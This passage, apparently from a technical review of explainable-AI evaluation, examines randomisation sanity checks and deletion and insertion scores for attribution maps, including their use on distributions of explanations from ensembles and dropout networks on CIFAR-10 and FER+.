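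The comparison between sampling methods was not quite fair, because only the ensemble varied the layers before the last one. The spread with Flipout consistently fell as more layers became random, perhaps because random weights in the earlier layers weaken the signal on its way back to the input. That would shrink all the sampled maps and therefore their spread, but the ratio of the spread to the mean might not have changed.

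A further problem with the label test on these data is that the network is far too small to memorise thousands of shuffled prices. Its layers of 8, 8, 8 and 1 units have 225 weights, including the constants. The best such a network could do on new houses is to predict the average price for every one. Its maps would then be blank and have no spread, which would be a correct explanation but count as a failure. The ensemble did show a larger spread with shuffled labels, so its members evidently did not all predict the average price. A fairer test would use a network large enough to memorise the labels, as in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

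Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye also relaxed their criterion for LIME with the ensemble. They had expected the spread to keep growing as they randomised more weights. It rose when they randomised the first weights and then stayed constant, but they still counted this as a pass. They present the experiments as a demonstration of the tests rather than a final evaluation of the methods.

### On CIFAR-10, a pass meant something else

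For the images, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye did not check whether the spread grew. They measured the structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps before and after randomisation, and counted a lower similarity as a pass. For shuffled labels the results were:

| Method | Similarity of mean maps | Similarity of spread maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.894 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.252 | 0.510 |

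A value of 1 means the maps are identical. The spread map for Integrated Gradients therefore changed very little when the network learned meaningless labels, but the table still lists this as a pass.

SSIM can't show whether the spread grew, as one can see from its formula. It compares a small patch of one map with the same patch of the other using

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{k_1 + 2mm'}{k_1 + m^2 + m'^2}\cdot\frac{k_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}}{k_2 + v + v'}$$

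where $m$ and $m'$ are the means of the two patches, $v$ and $v'$ their variances, $\mathrm{cov}$ the covariance between them, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ small constants. If the spread doubles at every pixel, each fraction is about 0.8 and the similarity is 0.64. If the spread halves at every pixel, the similarity is also 0.64.

For one image, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye report higher spread values with Guided Backpropagation after training on shuffled labels. In another example, the mean and spread maps of Integrated Gradients became almost blank as more layers received random weights. The spread therefore fell, unless the blankness came from how they drew the maps. This example would count as a failure by the criterion they applied to the housing data.

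The similarities also have no baseline. Spread maps would differ somewhat even between two networks trained on the correct labels with different random seeds, or between two sets of dropout draws from one network. If two properly trained networks had a similarity of 0.9, for example, the 0.894 for Integrated Gradients would show almost no effect of the shuffled labels.

A baseline is even more necessary when the maps are noisy. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given patch averages and no negative covariance, expected similarity is lowest when the maps are uncorrelated. A method that returned new random noise each time would therefore score among the best on a test that rewards low similarity. They conclude that such a test can't separate the effect of randomising the network from the amount of noise in the maps.

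### The order of the layers

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye randomise the layers closest to the input first, whereas *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* starts at the output. The order matters greatly for Guided Backpropagation, which depends mainly on the early layers. Starting at the output leaves these layers intact, so the map stays the same through many stages and the method fails. Starting at the input changes the map immediately. The early layers then remain randomised, so the later stages can't show whether the map depends on the layers that decide between the classes. The method's pass in the newer test is therefore compatible with its failure in the older one, and it does not answer the objection about image recovery.

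Binder and colleagues note that starting the randomisation at the input removes the strongly activated features that would otherwise survive, so the test might measure something more realistic. Randomising one layer at a time, which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also did, would show which layers affect the spread.

### Disputes over what a failure means

Binder and colleagues give several reasons why even a faithful map should change only partly when the randomisation starts at the output. If the early layers don't respond to a pixel, later layers can't use it, whatever their weights. A correct map therefore gives that pixel a score of zero before and after randomisation. Likewise, if none of the sampled networks responds to a pixel, its spread is zero and should stay zero while the early layers are intact.

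Strong signals from the early layers also tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for how much groups of units contribute to the next layer when the weights above them are random. If one group has activations ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit in that layer. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged, randomising that layer may hardly affect the output. Binder and colleagues saw this in ResNet-34, where the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still strongly correlated. When the output barely changes, a map that changed completely would be misleading.

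Binder and colleagues also review earlier criticisms of the tests. One is that Integrated Gradients appeared to fail when the signs were ignored. Other critics found that the same explanation method can pass or fail depending on the task and the network. Binder and colleagues still accept the principle that changing the weights should change the network's behaviour and therefore its explanation. They recommend using the tests only to check whether the explanation changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

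Researchers still use the original test to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of an image model from the output downwards and found that the resulting maps differed considerably from the originals. It took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test does not support that inference, because low similarity shows only that the maps changed, and noise can also lower the similarity.

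The criticisms of randomisation tests don't refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the class, because the evidence for that claim doesn't require random weights. Sixt and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and changed only the class to explain. One could do the same with an ensemble by computing each member's maps for "truck" and "frog". If a member's two maps are about as similar as different members' maps for "truck", the small spread is no evidence that the networks agree on why the image shows a truck.

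## How deletion and insertion scores work and where they mislead

One way to test an attribution map is to alter the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the network's output changes. If the score for "truck" drops sharply when those pixels are removed, the network was presumably using them. Deletion and insertion scores use this test to measure the map's faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what the network uses.

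In 2015, Bach and colleagues tested their relevance maps on handwritten digits by flipping the highest-scoring pixels, a procedure known as pixel flipping. Samek, Binder and colleagues extended it to patches of photographs. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko gave deletion and insertion their current form in *RISE* (2018). RISE is itself an attribution method that covers an image with thousands of random masks and gives a pixel a high score if the network stays confident when that pixel is visible. According to *POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022), Petsiuk and colleagues had noticed that an object's outline may not match the features that decide its class, so comparing maps with outlines was not enough.

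### From a ranking to a number

The deletion score takes six steps:

1. Fix the network, the image and the class to explain.
2. Sort the pixels by their attribution, highest first.
3. Record the class score for the intact image.
4. Put a replacement value, such as grey, in the highest-ranked 1% of the pixels and record the class score again.
5. Continue down the ranking until no original pixel remains.
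6. Plot the recorded scores against the share of pixels replaced and compute the area under the curve.

Insertion uses the same ranking but starts with an image of only replacement values and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. A good map should give a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so one can score anything that ranks pixels, including a mean map or a spread map.

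Here is an example with steps of 25%:

| Share of pixels changed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class score during deletion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Class score during insertion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion score of

$$0.25\left(\frac{0.9}{2} + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{0.1}{2}\right) = 0.30$$

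and the same calculation gives an insertion score of 0.70.

The two class scores in every column add up to 1. This happens whenever the class score is a linear function of the pixels and the replacement values are fixed, because deletion then takes away exactly what insertion adds. The deletion and insertion scores would then have the same sum for every map, so both would rank the maps in the same order.

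Real networks are far from linear, and on them the two scores can disagree. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) scored eleven existing methods on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. With the VGG-16 network, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score (0.039) and the worst insertion score (0.098), while Grad-CAM scored 0.102 on deletion and 0.453 on insertion. This is probably because Integrated Gradients highlights scattered pixels. Changing a few of them disturbs textures all over the image, but a few scattered original pixels on a plain background don't form a recognisable object. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) also found that deletion and insertion gave contradictory results, and they doubt that both measure faithfulness.

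### The network's confidence changes the score

Suppose another network gives half the class score at every step of the example. The deletion score falls to 0.15, which looks better, and the insertion score falls to 0.35, which looks worse. The ranking of the pixels and the share of the score lost at each step haven't changed.

This affects real comparisons, such as one in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026), which scored Integrated Gradients on ImageNet with two networks. The deletion and insertion scores were 0.123 and 0.126 for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 0.344 and 0.368 for PVT-v2-B2, a vision transformer. The ResNet-50 maps look better by deletion and worse by insertion. Both scores are higher for the transformer because it gave the right class a higher average probability on the altered images.

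One remedy is to divide both scores by the class score of the intact image, which gives 0.33 for deletion and 0.78 for insertion, both before and after the halving. If the replacement image also gets a substantial class score, one can subtract it from the numerator and the denominator before dividing. This gives (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.25 for deletion and 0.75 for insertion. This version becomes unstable when the network scores the intact and replacement images almost equally.

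A second remedy is to compare the map's deletion score with that of a random pixel order. If removing pixels at random gave class scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the random deletion score would be 0.50. The map's 0.30 is 60% of that. Halving all the class scores would leave this ratio unchanged but shrink the difference from 0.20 to 0.10. Nielsen and colleagues normalise their curves with a random order, which helps because they compare three networks with accuracies of 84%, 70% and 68%. A random order also shows whether a low deletion score is meaningful, because if random removal also gives 0.30, the map has ranked the pixels no better than chance.

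Englebert and colleagues combine the two scores by subtracting deletion from insertion. In the example the difference is 0.40, but halving the class scores reduces it to 0.20, so subtraction doesn't correct for a network's confidence. It does cancel a constant added to every class score. An increase of 0.05, for example, would raise both areas by 0.05 and leave the difference at 0.40.

### Steps, outputs, signs and ties

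The scores also depend on small choices such as the step size. Englebert and colleagues change 224 of an image's 50,176 pixels at a time, while Kavak and Wachinger use 100 steps. Nielsen and colleagues use steps of 5% and stop at 45%, because the accuracy changes most at the beginning. If replacing the top 1% of pixels cuts the class score from 0.9 to 0.1, where it stays, steps of 1% give a deletion score of 0.104 and steps of 25% give 0.20. The formula for the area also varies. Zhang and McMillan average the recorded scores, which in the worked example would give 0.34 instead of 0.30.

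The choice between probabilities and raw class scores (logits) can reverse a comparison. Suppose a network has two classes, the rival's raw score stays at 0, and two maps lead to these curves:

| | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Deletion score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map A, raw score | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3.25 |
| Map B, raw score | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Map A, probability | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
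| Map B, probability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Map A ranks the largest piece of evidence first, so it does better when the test uses raw scores. It does worse when the test uses probabilities, because a raw score of 3 still gives 95% confidence. Nielsen and colleagues record accuracy over many images, and accuracy does not reflect any change too small to alter the predicted class.

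Signs matter because a colour image has three attributions per pixel, which must be combined before the pixels are ranked. Kavak and Wachinger tested the plain gradient with and without its signs. For ResNet-50 on photographs of cats and dogs, the insertion score was 0.396 with absolute values and 0.177 with signs. The deletion score was slightly better with signs, at 0.179 compared with 0.197 for absolute values.

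When a map is zero over most of the image, the deletion score depends on how ties are broken. Suppose three pixels contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0 to the class score, and a map gives the first pixel a positive score and the others zero. The deletion score is 0.23 if the second pixel is removed next, and 0.33 if the third is. Kavak and Wachinger break ties in reading order, so in an outdoor photo, tied pixels in the sky are removed before those on the ground. Averaging the score over several random orders of the tied pixels would avoid this bias.

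### Each replacement value suits certain methods

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline* (posted online in December 2025), examine how much the results depend on the replacement value. They begin with a linear model, in which each feature $x_i$ has a weight $w_i$. Replacing a feature with the value $r_i$ lowers the class score by

$$(x_i - r_i)\,w_i$$

so the lowest deletion score comes from removing the features with the largest such products first. With zero as the replacement value, Picard and colleagues prove that Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce this order. More generally, the formula is exactly the Integrated Gradients score with $r$ as the reference input. In a linear model, then, a deletion test with grey replacement favours Integrated Gradients from a grey reference input, and one with black replacement favours a black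 reference input.

As an example, the table lists the class score for a model with weights (3, 1) and the input (1, 2) before any change, after the first change and after both.

| Treatment of removed features | Feature 1 first | Feature 2 first | Better order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set to 0 | 5, 2, 0 | 5, 3, 0 | Feature 1 first |
| Set to 1 | 5, 5, 4 | 5, 4, 4 | Feature 2 first |
| Add noise with an average of 0.5 | 5, 6.5, 7 | 5, 5.5, 7 | Feature 2 first |

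For the last row, Picard and colleagues state that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad give the best order. This appears to be a sign error. Noise with a positive average raises the class score when the weight is positive, so deleting the inputs with the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion score, and this is the reverse of the gradient's order. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on the weights alone in one case and on both the weights and inputs in another.

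One study tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 network, over 2,000 ImageNet images and 11 replacement values. The replacement values included zero, a random colour, two kinds of noise, the average colour of the dataset or the image, and shuffled pixels. The methods' deletion ranking changed considerably with the replacement value, so a researcher could choose a value that makes a favoured method look good. Their insertion ranking was much more stable for ResNet-50, but less so for a vision transformer.

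Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of explanation methods still changes with the replacement value when the deletion score is subtracted from the insertion score. They tested 12 methods with 10 replacement values. Earlier researchers had found this difference to be fairly stable, but Picard and colleagues suggest that the earlier tests used only replacement values that remove little information. A ranking that holds for several quite different replacement values is therefore much better evidence than a ranking based on one.

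### Images unlike the training data

The main objection to both scores is that they rely on the network's response to images unlike anything in its training data, such as a photograph with half its pixels painted grey. If the class score falls, the network may have lost the information it was using, or it may be responding unpredictably to a strange image.

Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of its nearest neighbour in the training data. They found that about 80% of the insertion score came from unfamiliar images, while most of the deletion score came from familiar ones. They conclude that insertion mainly measures how a network handles unfamiliar images. They think the insertion ranking is stable because maps score higher when they produce a familiar image sooner.

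The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A good deletion curve falls early, so most of the area under it must come from images that are still largely intact. In the worked example, 79% of the deletion score comes from the first half of the curve. More importantly, the ranking of methods depends on where their curves differ, which may not be where most of the area is.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed an early solution in 2019 called ROAR (remove and retrain). They removed the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the training and test data, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured how far its accuracy fell. The new network is therefore tested on images altered in the same way as those it was trained on. But comparing ten attribution methods at five levels of removal requires training fifty new networks, even without repeats.

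Nielsen and colleagues object that ROAR evaluates an explanation on a different network from the one being explained. In the earlier toy example with two identical features, the map for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ correctly gives $x_1$ all the credit. But removing $x_1$ and retraining produces a network that uses $x_2$ and is just as accurate, so ROAR would count the correct explanation as a failure.

ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong, Leemann and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the original network and fills the gaps more naturally, replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This takes far less computation than retraining. However, neighbouring pixels may contain the information that the test is supposed to remove, and a large gap will still look like a blur.

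More realistic filling makes the same drawback worse. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow first, but a generative model fills the gap with more snow, so the class score doesn't fall. In another example, one map highlighted random pixels and the other a coherent region, but both got the same deletion scores because the filled-in images had the same content.

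At the other extreme, a network can confidently assign even a plain image to a class, as a ResNet-50 did with several of the replacement images. Picard and colleagues also found that replacement values that removed more information produced stranger images. They instead compute a replacement image for each network that brings the inputs to the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. This achieved a better trade-off than the usual values. However, the computation may not find the best such image, and because each network needs its own image, scores are harder to compare between networks.

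Nielsen and colleagues add a faint copy of the attribution map to the image, instead of removing pixels, and measure how far the accuracy falls. The plain gradient did best, but the test almost guarantees this because, for a change of a given small size, the gradient is by definition the direction that changes the output fastest.

### High insertion scores from different internal features

Zhang and McMillan asked what happens if someone designs a map purely to get a high insertion score. For each share $q$ of replaced pixels, their method looks for a mask $\alpha_q$ with values between 0 (replaced) and 1 (original). It minimises

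$$-f\big(\alpha_q x + (1-\alpha_q)R\big) + \beta\left|\sum_p \alpha_q[p] - (1-q)N\right|$$

where $f$ is the raw class score, $R$ the replacement image, $N$ the number of pixels and $\beta$ a constant. The second term keeps the visible area at the intended size. They computed masks for five values of $q$, each inside the next larger one, and averaged them to get a map.

The maps had by far the highest insertion scores, but they were fragmented and had poor deletion scores. To find out how the network reached its high class scores, Zhang and McMillan switched off part of it:

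1. Run the intact image through the network and look at the channels in a late layer, each of which detects some feature.
2. Switch off the channel whose loss lowers the class probability most, and repeat until the probability has halved.
3. Compute the insertion score again with these channels off, and divide it by the original insertion score.

If the network relies on the same features in the altered images as in the intact one, the insertion score should drop sharply. The table shows results for ImageNet, including the share that survived.

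| Map | VGG-16: insertion | VGG-16: deletion | VGG-16: surviving | ResNet-50: insertion | ResNet-50: deletion | ResNet-50: surviving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.335 |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
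| Optimised with filter | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |

The optimised maps kept about 80% of their insertion score, compared with roughly 40% for the existing methods. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method, so the effect depends on which channels are switched off. The optimised masks evidently made the network recognise the class through features that mattered little for the intact photograph.

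A second test used a completely black image. Zhang and McMillan optimised the masks towards each of the 999 classes that the network did not already predict for it. The convolutional networks then predicted the target class in 93 to 100% of cases. The image contained no evidence for any class, so the shape of the mask alone was enough to produce these predictions.

The filter in the last row of the table blocks any optimisation step that would move an internal signal further from its value for the intact image. It lowered the insertion score, though the score remained higher than those of the existing methods, and reduced the success rate on black images to 0.1%.

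Comparing internal signals directly gave less clear results. In the last block of layers, the optimised maps had the largest squared deviation from the intact image, but Integrated Gradients had a lower cosine similarity to it on both networks. On a vision transformer, where the test masks image patches instead of channels, the black images were clearer evidence than the surviving share, which was 0.453 for the optimised maps and slightly higher for two existing methods.

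These experiments show that a high insertion score is not enough to establish faithfulness. They don't show that the same weakness inflates the scores of ordinary attribution methods, since producing the effect took hundreds of optimisation steps per image. The problem is most serious when researchers tune a method on the score they later report.

### The scores in a recent comparison

Kavak and Wachinger's November 2026 study is a careful example of current practice. They tested whether Integrated Gradients improves when a generative model supplies a curved path from a noise image to the photograph, as several recent papers had reported. They compared 15 methods on three datasets and two networks. They scored the methods by class probability and replaced pixels with the average colour of the training data rather than black, which would have matched the reference input of ordinary Integrated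 Gradients. The table gives averages over all six combinations of dataset and network. The last column shows how similar a map is to the map for a random other class, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Similarity between classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.612 |
| Curved path from a generative model | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.585 |
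| Straight path between the same two images | 0.137 | 0.333 | 0.546 |
| Straight path from one random noise image | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.527 |
| Average over 16 random noise images | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.400 |

Replacing the curved path with a straight one hardly changed the scores, so the curve does not explain why the generative method did better than the black reference. Random noise, with no generative model, did slightly better still. These comparisons are good evidence because each one changes little besides the factor being tested.

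The advantage over the black reference is less certain. On a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), the noise averages 0 and the average ImageNet colour is between −0.19 and −0.03, so the noise is centred close to the replacement value, which the linear analysis predicts will help. That can't be the whole explanation, because training images should average to about the same colour, yet a method that uses them as references scored only 0.174 and 0.372. The averaged noise maps were also more specific to the class and located objects better, and neither result depends on a replacement value.

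Kavak and Wachinger point out that an earlier method, DiffIG, steered its paths with a model trained to predict insertion minus deletion, and its designers then reported results on that same measure. The steering made little difference in this case, since the method kept 96 to 99% of its best score without it.

Other tests are also needed because the insertion score may not reveal that a method is insensitive to the class being explained. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients both had an insertion score of 0.126. But the similarity between maps for different classes was 0.955 for Guided Backpropagation, which is known to be insensitive to the class, and 0.489 for Integrated Gradients.

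### Removing words instead of pixels

For language models, the features are tokens. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) removed or added 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the model's answer differed from the original. Because these scores measure change in the answer, the usual directions are reversed, and a good map has a high deletion score and a low insertion score.

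The two scores also disagreed for the model Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews. Integrated Gradients had a slightly worse deletion score than a random order (0.169 versus 0.177) but a clearly better insertion score (0.128 versus 0.172).

Text with missing words is also unlike normal text, so other researchers introduced a softer test. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution, sets the others to zero, and measures how much of the model's original output remains. Huang and Chan found that this favours maps with high average scores because those maps keep more words. On the film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132, better than Integrated Gradients, which kept 18 and scored 0.089.

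Their correction raises every attribution to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. For example, attributions of (0.8, 0.4) keep 60% of two words on average and (0.4, 0.2) keep 30%, although both rank the words in the same order. With $\alpha = 0.41$, the second pair becomes roughly (0.69, 0.52) and also keeps 60%. After the correction, Integrated Gradients beat the random map on the film reviews by 0.585 to 0.551. Even then, most methods beat random attributions only when more than half of the words remained.

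A companion test removes the important words instead of keeping them. Huang and Chan's attribution method had the best average across five datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.919 against 0.768 for attention weights. However, they chose the number of layers it uses for each dataset and model based on its performance on these same tests. One dataset also dominates the average, because its scores were around 2 while the other four had scores below 1. Without that dataset, attention weights lead by 0.567 to 0.550.

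## Applying deletion and insertion to a distribution of explanations

A deletion score requires one ranking of the pixels and one network to classify the altered images. An explanation distribution involves many of both, since a hundred dropout draws give a hundred maps and a hundred slightly different networks. Scoring the distribution therefore requires choosing which ranking and which network to use.

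For each image, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro compute a mean map and a spread map from the sampled maps, then run deletion and insertion twice, once ordering the pixels by mean and once by spread. Insertion starts from a noisy image. They don't specify the replacement value for deletion, or which of the sampled networks classifies the altered images.

They also report one score per class instead of one per image. They take a batch of images from one class, such as frogs, average the class scores at each share of removed pixels, and compute the area under the averaged curve. Each image keeps its own ranking, so this area equals the average of the images' individual areas. The class score doesn't show how much the images differ. Two images with deletion scores of 0.2 and 0.6 give the same result as two with 0.4. They kept 500 CIFAR-10 images for testing, so if the batches come from these, each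 class has about 50. If single-image scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, a class score would have a standard error of about 0.035.

### The CIFAR-10 scores

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro list the scores for each class but don't average them. The numbers are the same in the preprint and the workshop version. The following table shows the averages over the ten classes. GBP stands for Guided Backpropagation and IG for Integrated Gradients.

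| Sampling method | Pixels ranked by | GBP: insertion | GBP: deletion | IG: insertion | IG: deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble | Mean | 0.537 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.606 |
| Ensemble | Spread | 0.534 | 0.540 | 0.542 | 0.571 |
| Dropout | Mean | 0.551 | 0.320 | 0.582 | 0.368 |
| Dropout | Spread | 0.541 | 0.323 | 0.571 | 0.354 |
| DropConnect | Mean | 0.585 | 0.310 | 0.594 | 0.365 |
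| DropConnect | Spread | 0.562 | 0.310 | 0.575 | 0.345 |
| Flipout | Mean | 0.586 | 0.301 | 0.598 | 0.334 |
| Flipout | Spread | 0.557 | 0.299 | 0.589 | 0.337 |

For each of the four ways of sampling networks, the mean maps of Guided Backpropagation have the better (lower) deletion score, and those of Integrated Gradients have the better (higher) insertion score.

The deletion result is more consistent than the insertion result. Ten classes and four sampling methods give 40 comparisons between the mean maps. Guided Backpropagation has the lower deletion score in 31 of them and the higher one in 6, with 3 ties. For insertion, Integrated Gradients has only a slim advantage, with the better score in 19 comparisons against 16 for Guided Backpropagation. The 40 comparisons presumably use the same photographs, so they aren't independent.

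These scores don't test the claim that Guided Backpropagation gives the most certain explanations, because a map can have a good deletion score whether or not it varies between networks. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro also give no scores for the map of a single network, so the table can't show whether averaging the maps improved them. They don't score the coefficient of variation either.

### Why the spread map does almost as well as the mean map

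The average scores for the mean and spread maps differ by at most 0.035, and often by much less. With dropout and Guided Backpropagation, the difference is 0.010 for insertion and 0.003 for deletion. Such small differences are strange if the spread map shows where an explanation is unreliable, because removing the least reliable pixels first should not lower the class score as much as removing the most important ones.

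The likely reason is that pixels with large average scores also tend to have the scores that vary most. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of three pixels with weights 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and dropout switches off each pixel with probability 0.2. The gradients then have means of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. The mean map and the standard deviation map put the pixels in the same order, so they get identical deletion and insertion scores.

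Integrated Gradients adds another link between the mean and the spread, because it scales a pixel's attribution by the pixel's distance from the reference input, which is the same in every sampled network. With a black reference, a nearly black pixel therefore gets a small mean and a small spread. Pixels that no sampled network responds to have a mean and a spread of zero with either method.

The two rankings don't have to agree. In the earlier example with five networks, pixel A had a mean of 0.80 and a spread of 0.06, while pixel B had a mean of 0.54 and a spread of 0.44. The mean map ranks A first and the spread map ranks it last. If many pixels in the CIFAR-10 images behaved like A, the spread maps should have had clearly worse scores. The similar scores suggest that the spread maps mostly repeat how large the attributions are. (Two different rankings can also get similar scores by chance,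 so a rank correlation between the maps would be a more direct check.)

A low deletion score is therefore not evidence that a spread map measures uncertainty well. Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues make a related criticism in their work on REPEAT, a method for explaining the representations that networks learn. They point out that earlier methods measure how much a pixel's importance varies, which does not establish whether we can be certain the pixel is important.

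### Ensemble scores close to chance

The ensemble's deletion scores are far higher than the other sampling methods', at 0.55 to 0.61 for the mean maps compared with 0.30 to 0.37. Greater confidence on altered images can't fully explain this, because it should also raise the insertion scores, but the ensemble's are slightly lower than the others'.

One can make this argument exact. Let $f(T_q)$ be the class score when only the top-ranked share $q$ of the original pixels is visible, and $f(B_q)$ the class score when only the bottom-ranked share $q$ is visible. Insertion averages the first over all shares. Deletion averages the second, because removing the top 70% of the pixels leaves the bottom 30%. If both tests use the same replacement image, then

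$$\text{insertion} - \text{deletion} = \int_0^1 \big[f(T_q) - f(B_q)\big]\, dq$$

With a random order, the top and bottom pixels are interchangeable, so the expected difference is zero, however confident the network is.

For the mean maps from dropout, DropConnect and Flipout, the difference is between 0.21 and 0.29. For the ensemble, it is −0.02 with Guided Backpropagation and −0.06 with Integrated Gradients, so the ensemble's lowest-ranked pixels supported the class at least as well as its highest-ranked ones. However, the ensemble was the sampling method that passed all its randomisation tests on the housing data.

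The ensemble's maps may be that poor, but a difference in the procedure seems more likely, because both explanation methods show the same drop. For example, if deletion painted pixels black while insertion started from noise, the equation would not hold. Networks trained without dropout might then respond to black patches with unusual confidence. Decker et al. (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-Based Explanations*, found that image models often give unreliable probabilities for inputs altered in this way. Repeating both tests with a random pixel order would help to separate the two causes. If the random order also gave a deletion score well above its insertion score, the procedure would be the cause.

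### Frogs, dogs and airplanes

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that CIFAR-10 explanations are generally best for frogs and worst for dogs, citing high insertion and low deletion scores. The insertion scores support this conclusion, but the deletion scores don't. The table gives both scores for five classes, using dropout and mean Guided Backpropagation maps.

| Class | Insertion | Deletion | Difference | Deletion divided by insertion |
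| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frog | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Truck | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Bird | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Airplane | 0.37 | 0.45 | −0.08 | 1.22 |

Dogs have the lowest deletion score of the ten classes, which should count as the best. Frogs have one of the highest. The network probably just gives "frog" a high probability and "dog" a low one on most altered images, which raises both the deletion and insertion scores for frogs and lowers them for dogs.

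The difference between the scores still ranks frogs first, but airplanes now come last. The difference also depends on the network's confidence, unlike the ratio in the last column, which ranks trucks slightly ahead of frogs. With only about 50 images per class, the gap between trucks and frogs is too small to mean much.

Airplanes are also an exception, with Integrated Gradients beating Guided Backpropagation on both tests for all four ways of sampling. This may be because many airplanes appear against a plain sky. Guided Backpropagation highlights the edges of the airplane, but the network may also be using the blue background. Removing the sky first and comparing the drop in the class score would test this.

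### Faces and curves that rise

For FER+, the photographs of faces, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro found no general trend among the expressions. They attribute this to a difficult dataset and poor predictions. Averaging their scores over the eight expressions gives these results for the mean maps:

| Sampling method | GBP: insertion | GBP: deletion | IG: insertion | IG: deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
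| Ensemble | 0.296 | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.364 |
| Dropout | 0.399 | 0.293 | 0.421 | 0.311 |
| DropConnect | 0.209 | 0.256 | 0.305 | 0.239 |
| Flipout | 0.328 | 0.271 | 0.369 | 0.308 |

Some of the patterns seen on CIFAR-10 also appear here. The ensemble's insertion scores are again lower than its deletion scores, and the average scores for the spread maps (not shown) are within 0.015 of those for the mean maps.

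The DropConnect row is different because Integrated Gradients has the better average on both tests. Its insertion score is higher than its deletion score for all eight expressions, while the reverse is true for Guided Backpropagation. If both tests used the same replacement image, Guided Backpropagation's rankings were worse than a random order. This is evidence against the conclusion that Guided Backpropagation gives useful explanations regardless of how the networks are sampled.

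With Flipout, some deletion curves for faces rise, which means the network became more confident in an expression as it lost the pixels that supposedly supported it. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro call this anomalous and take it as another sign of poor explanations. The averages don't show this, because a rising curve and a falling curve can have the same area under them. For example, the area is 0.3 whether a straight line falls from 0.5 to 0.1 or rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

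A deletion curve can rise even when the map is perfect, because every curve starts at the class score of the intact image and ends at the class score of the replacement image. If a network gives "neutral" a probability of 0.2 for a photograph and 0.6 for a plain grey image, the curve has to rise from 0.2 to 0.6 with any map. Such a rise is especially likely on FER+, where the network often starts with a low score for the labelled expression.

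If a curve rises above both of its ends, the removed pixels were lowering the network's score for the expression, or the network responded erratically to unfamiliar images. Comparing it with the curve for a random removal order would show how much of the rise depends on the ranking.

### Which network to ask

The two toy networks from earlier, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, show how much a map's deletion score depends on the network used to compute it. At the input (1, 1), their gradient maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table gives each map's deletion score when features are replaced with zero one at a time. The mean map ranks the two features equally, so its score is the average over both deletion orders.

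| Map | First network | Second network | Averaged network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
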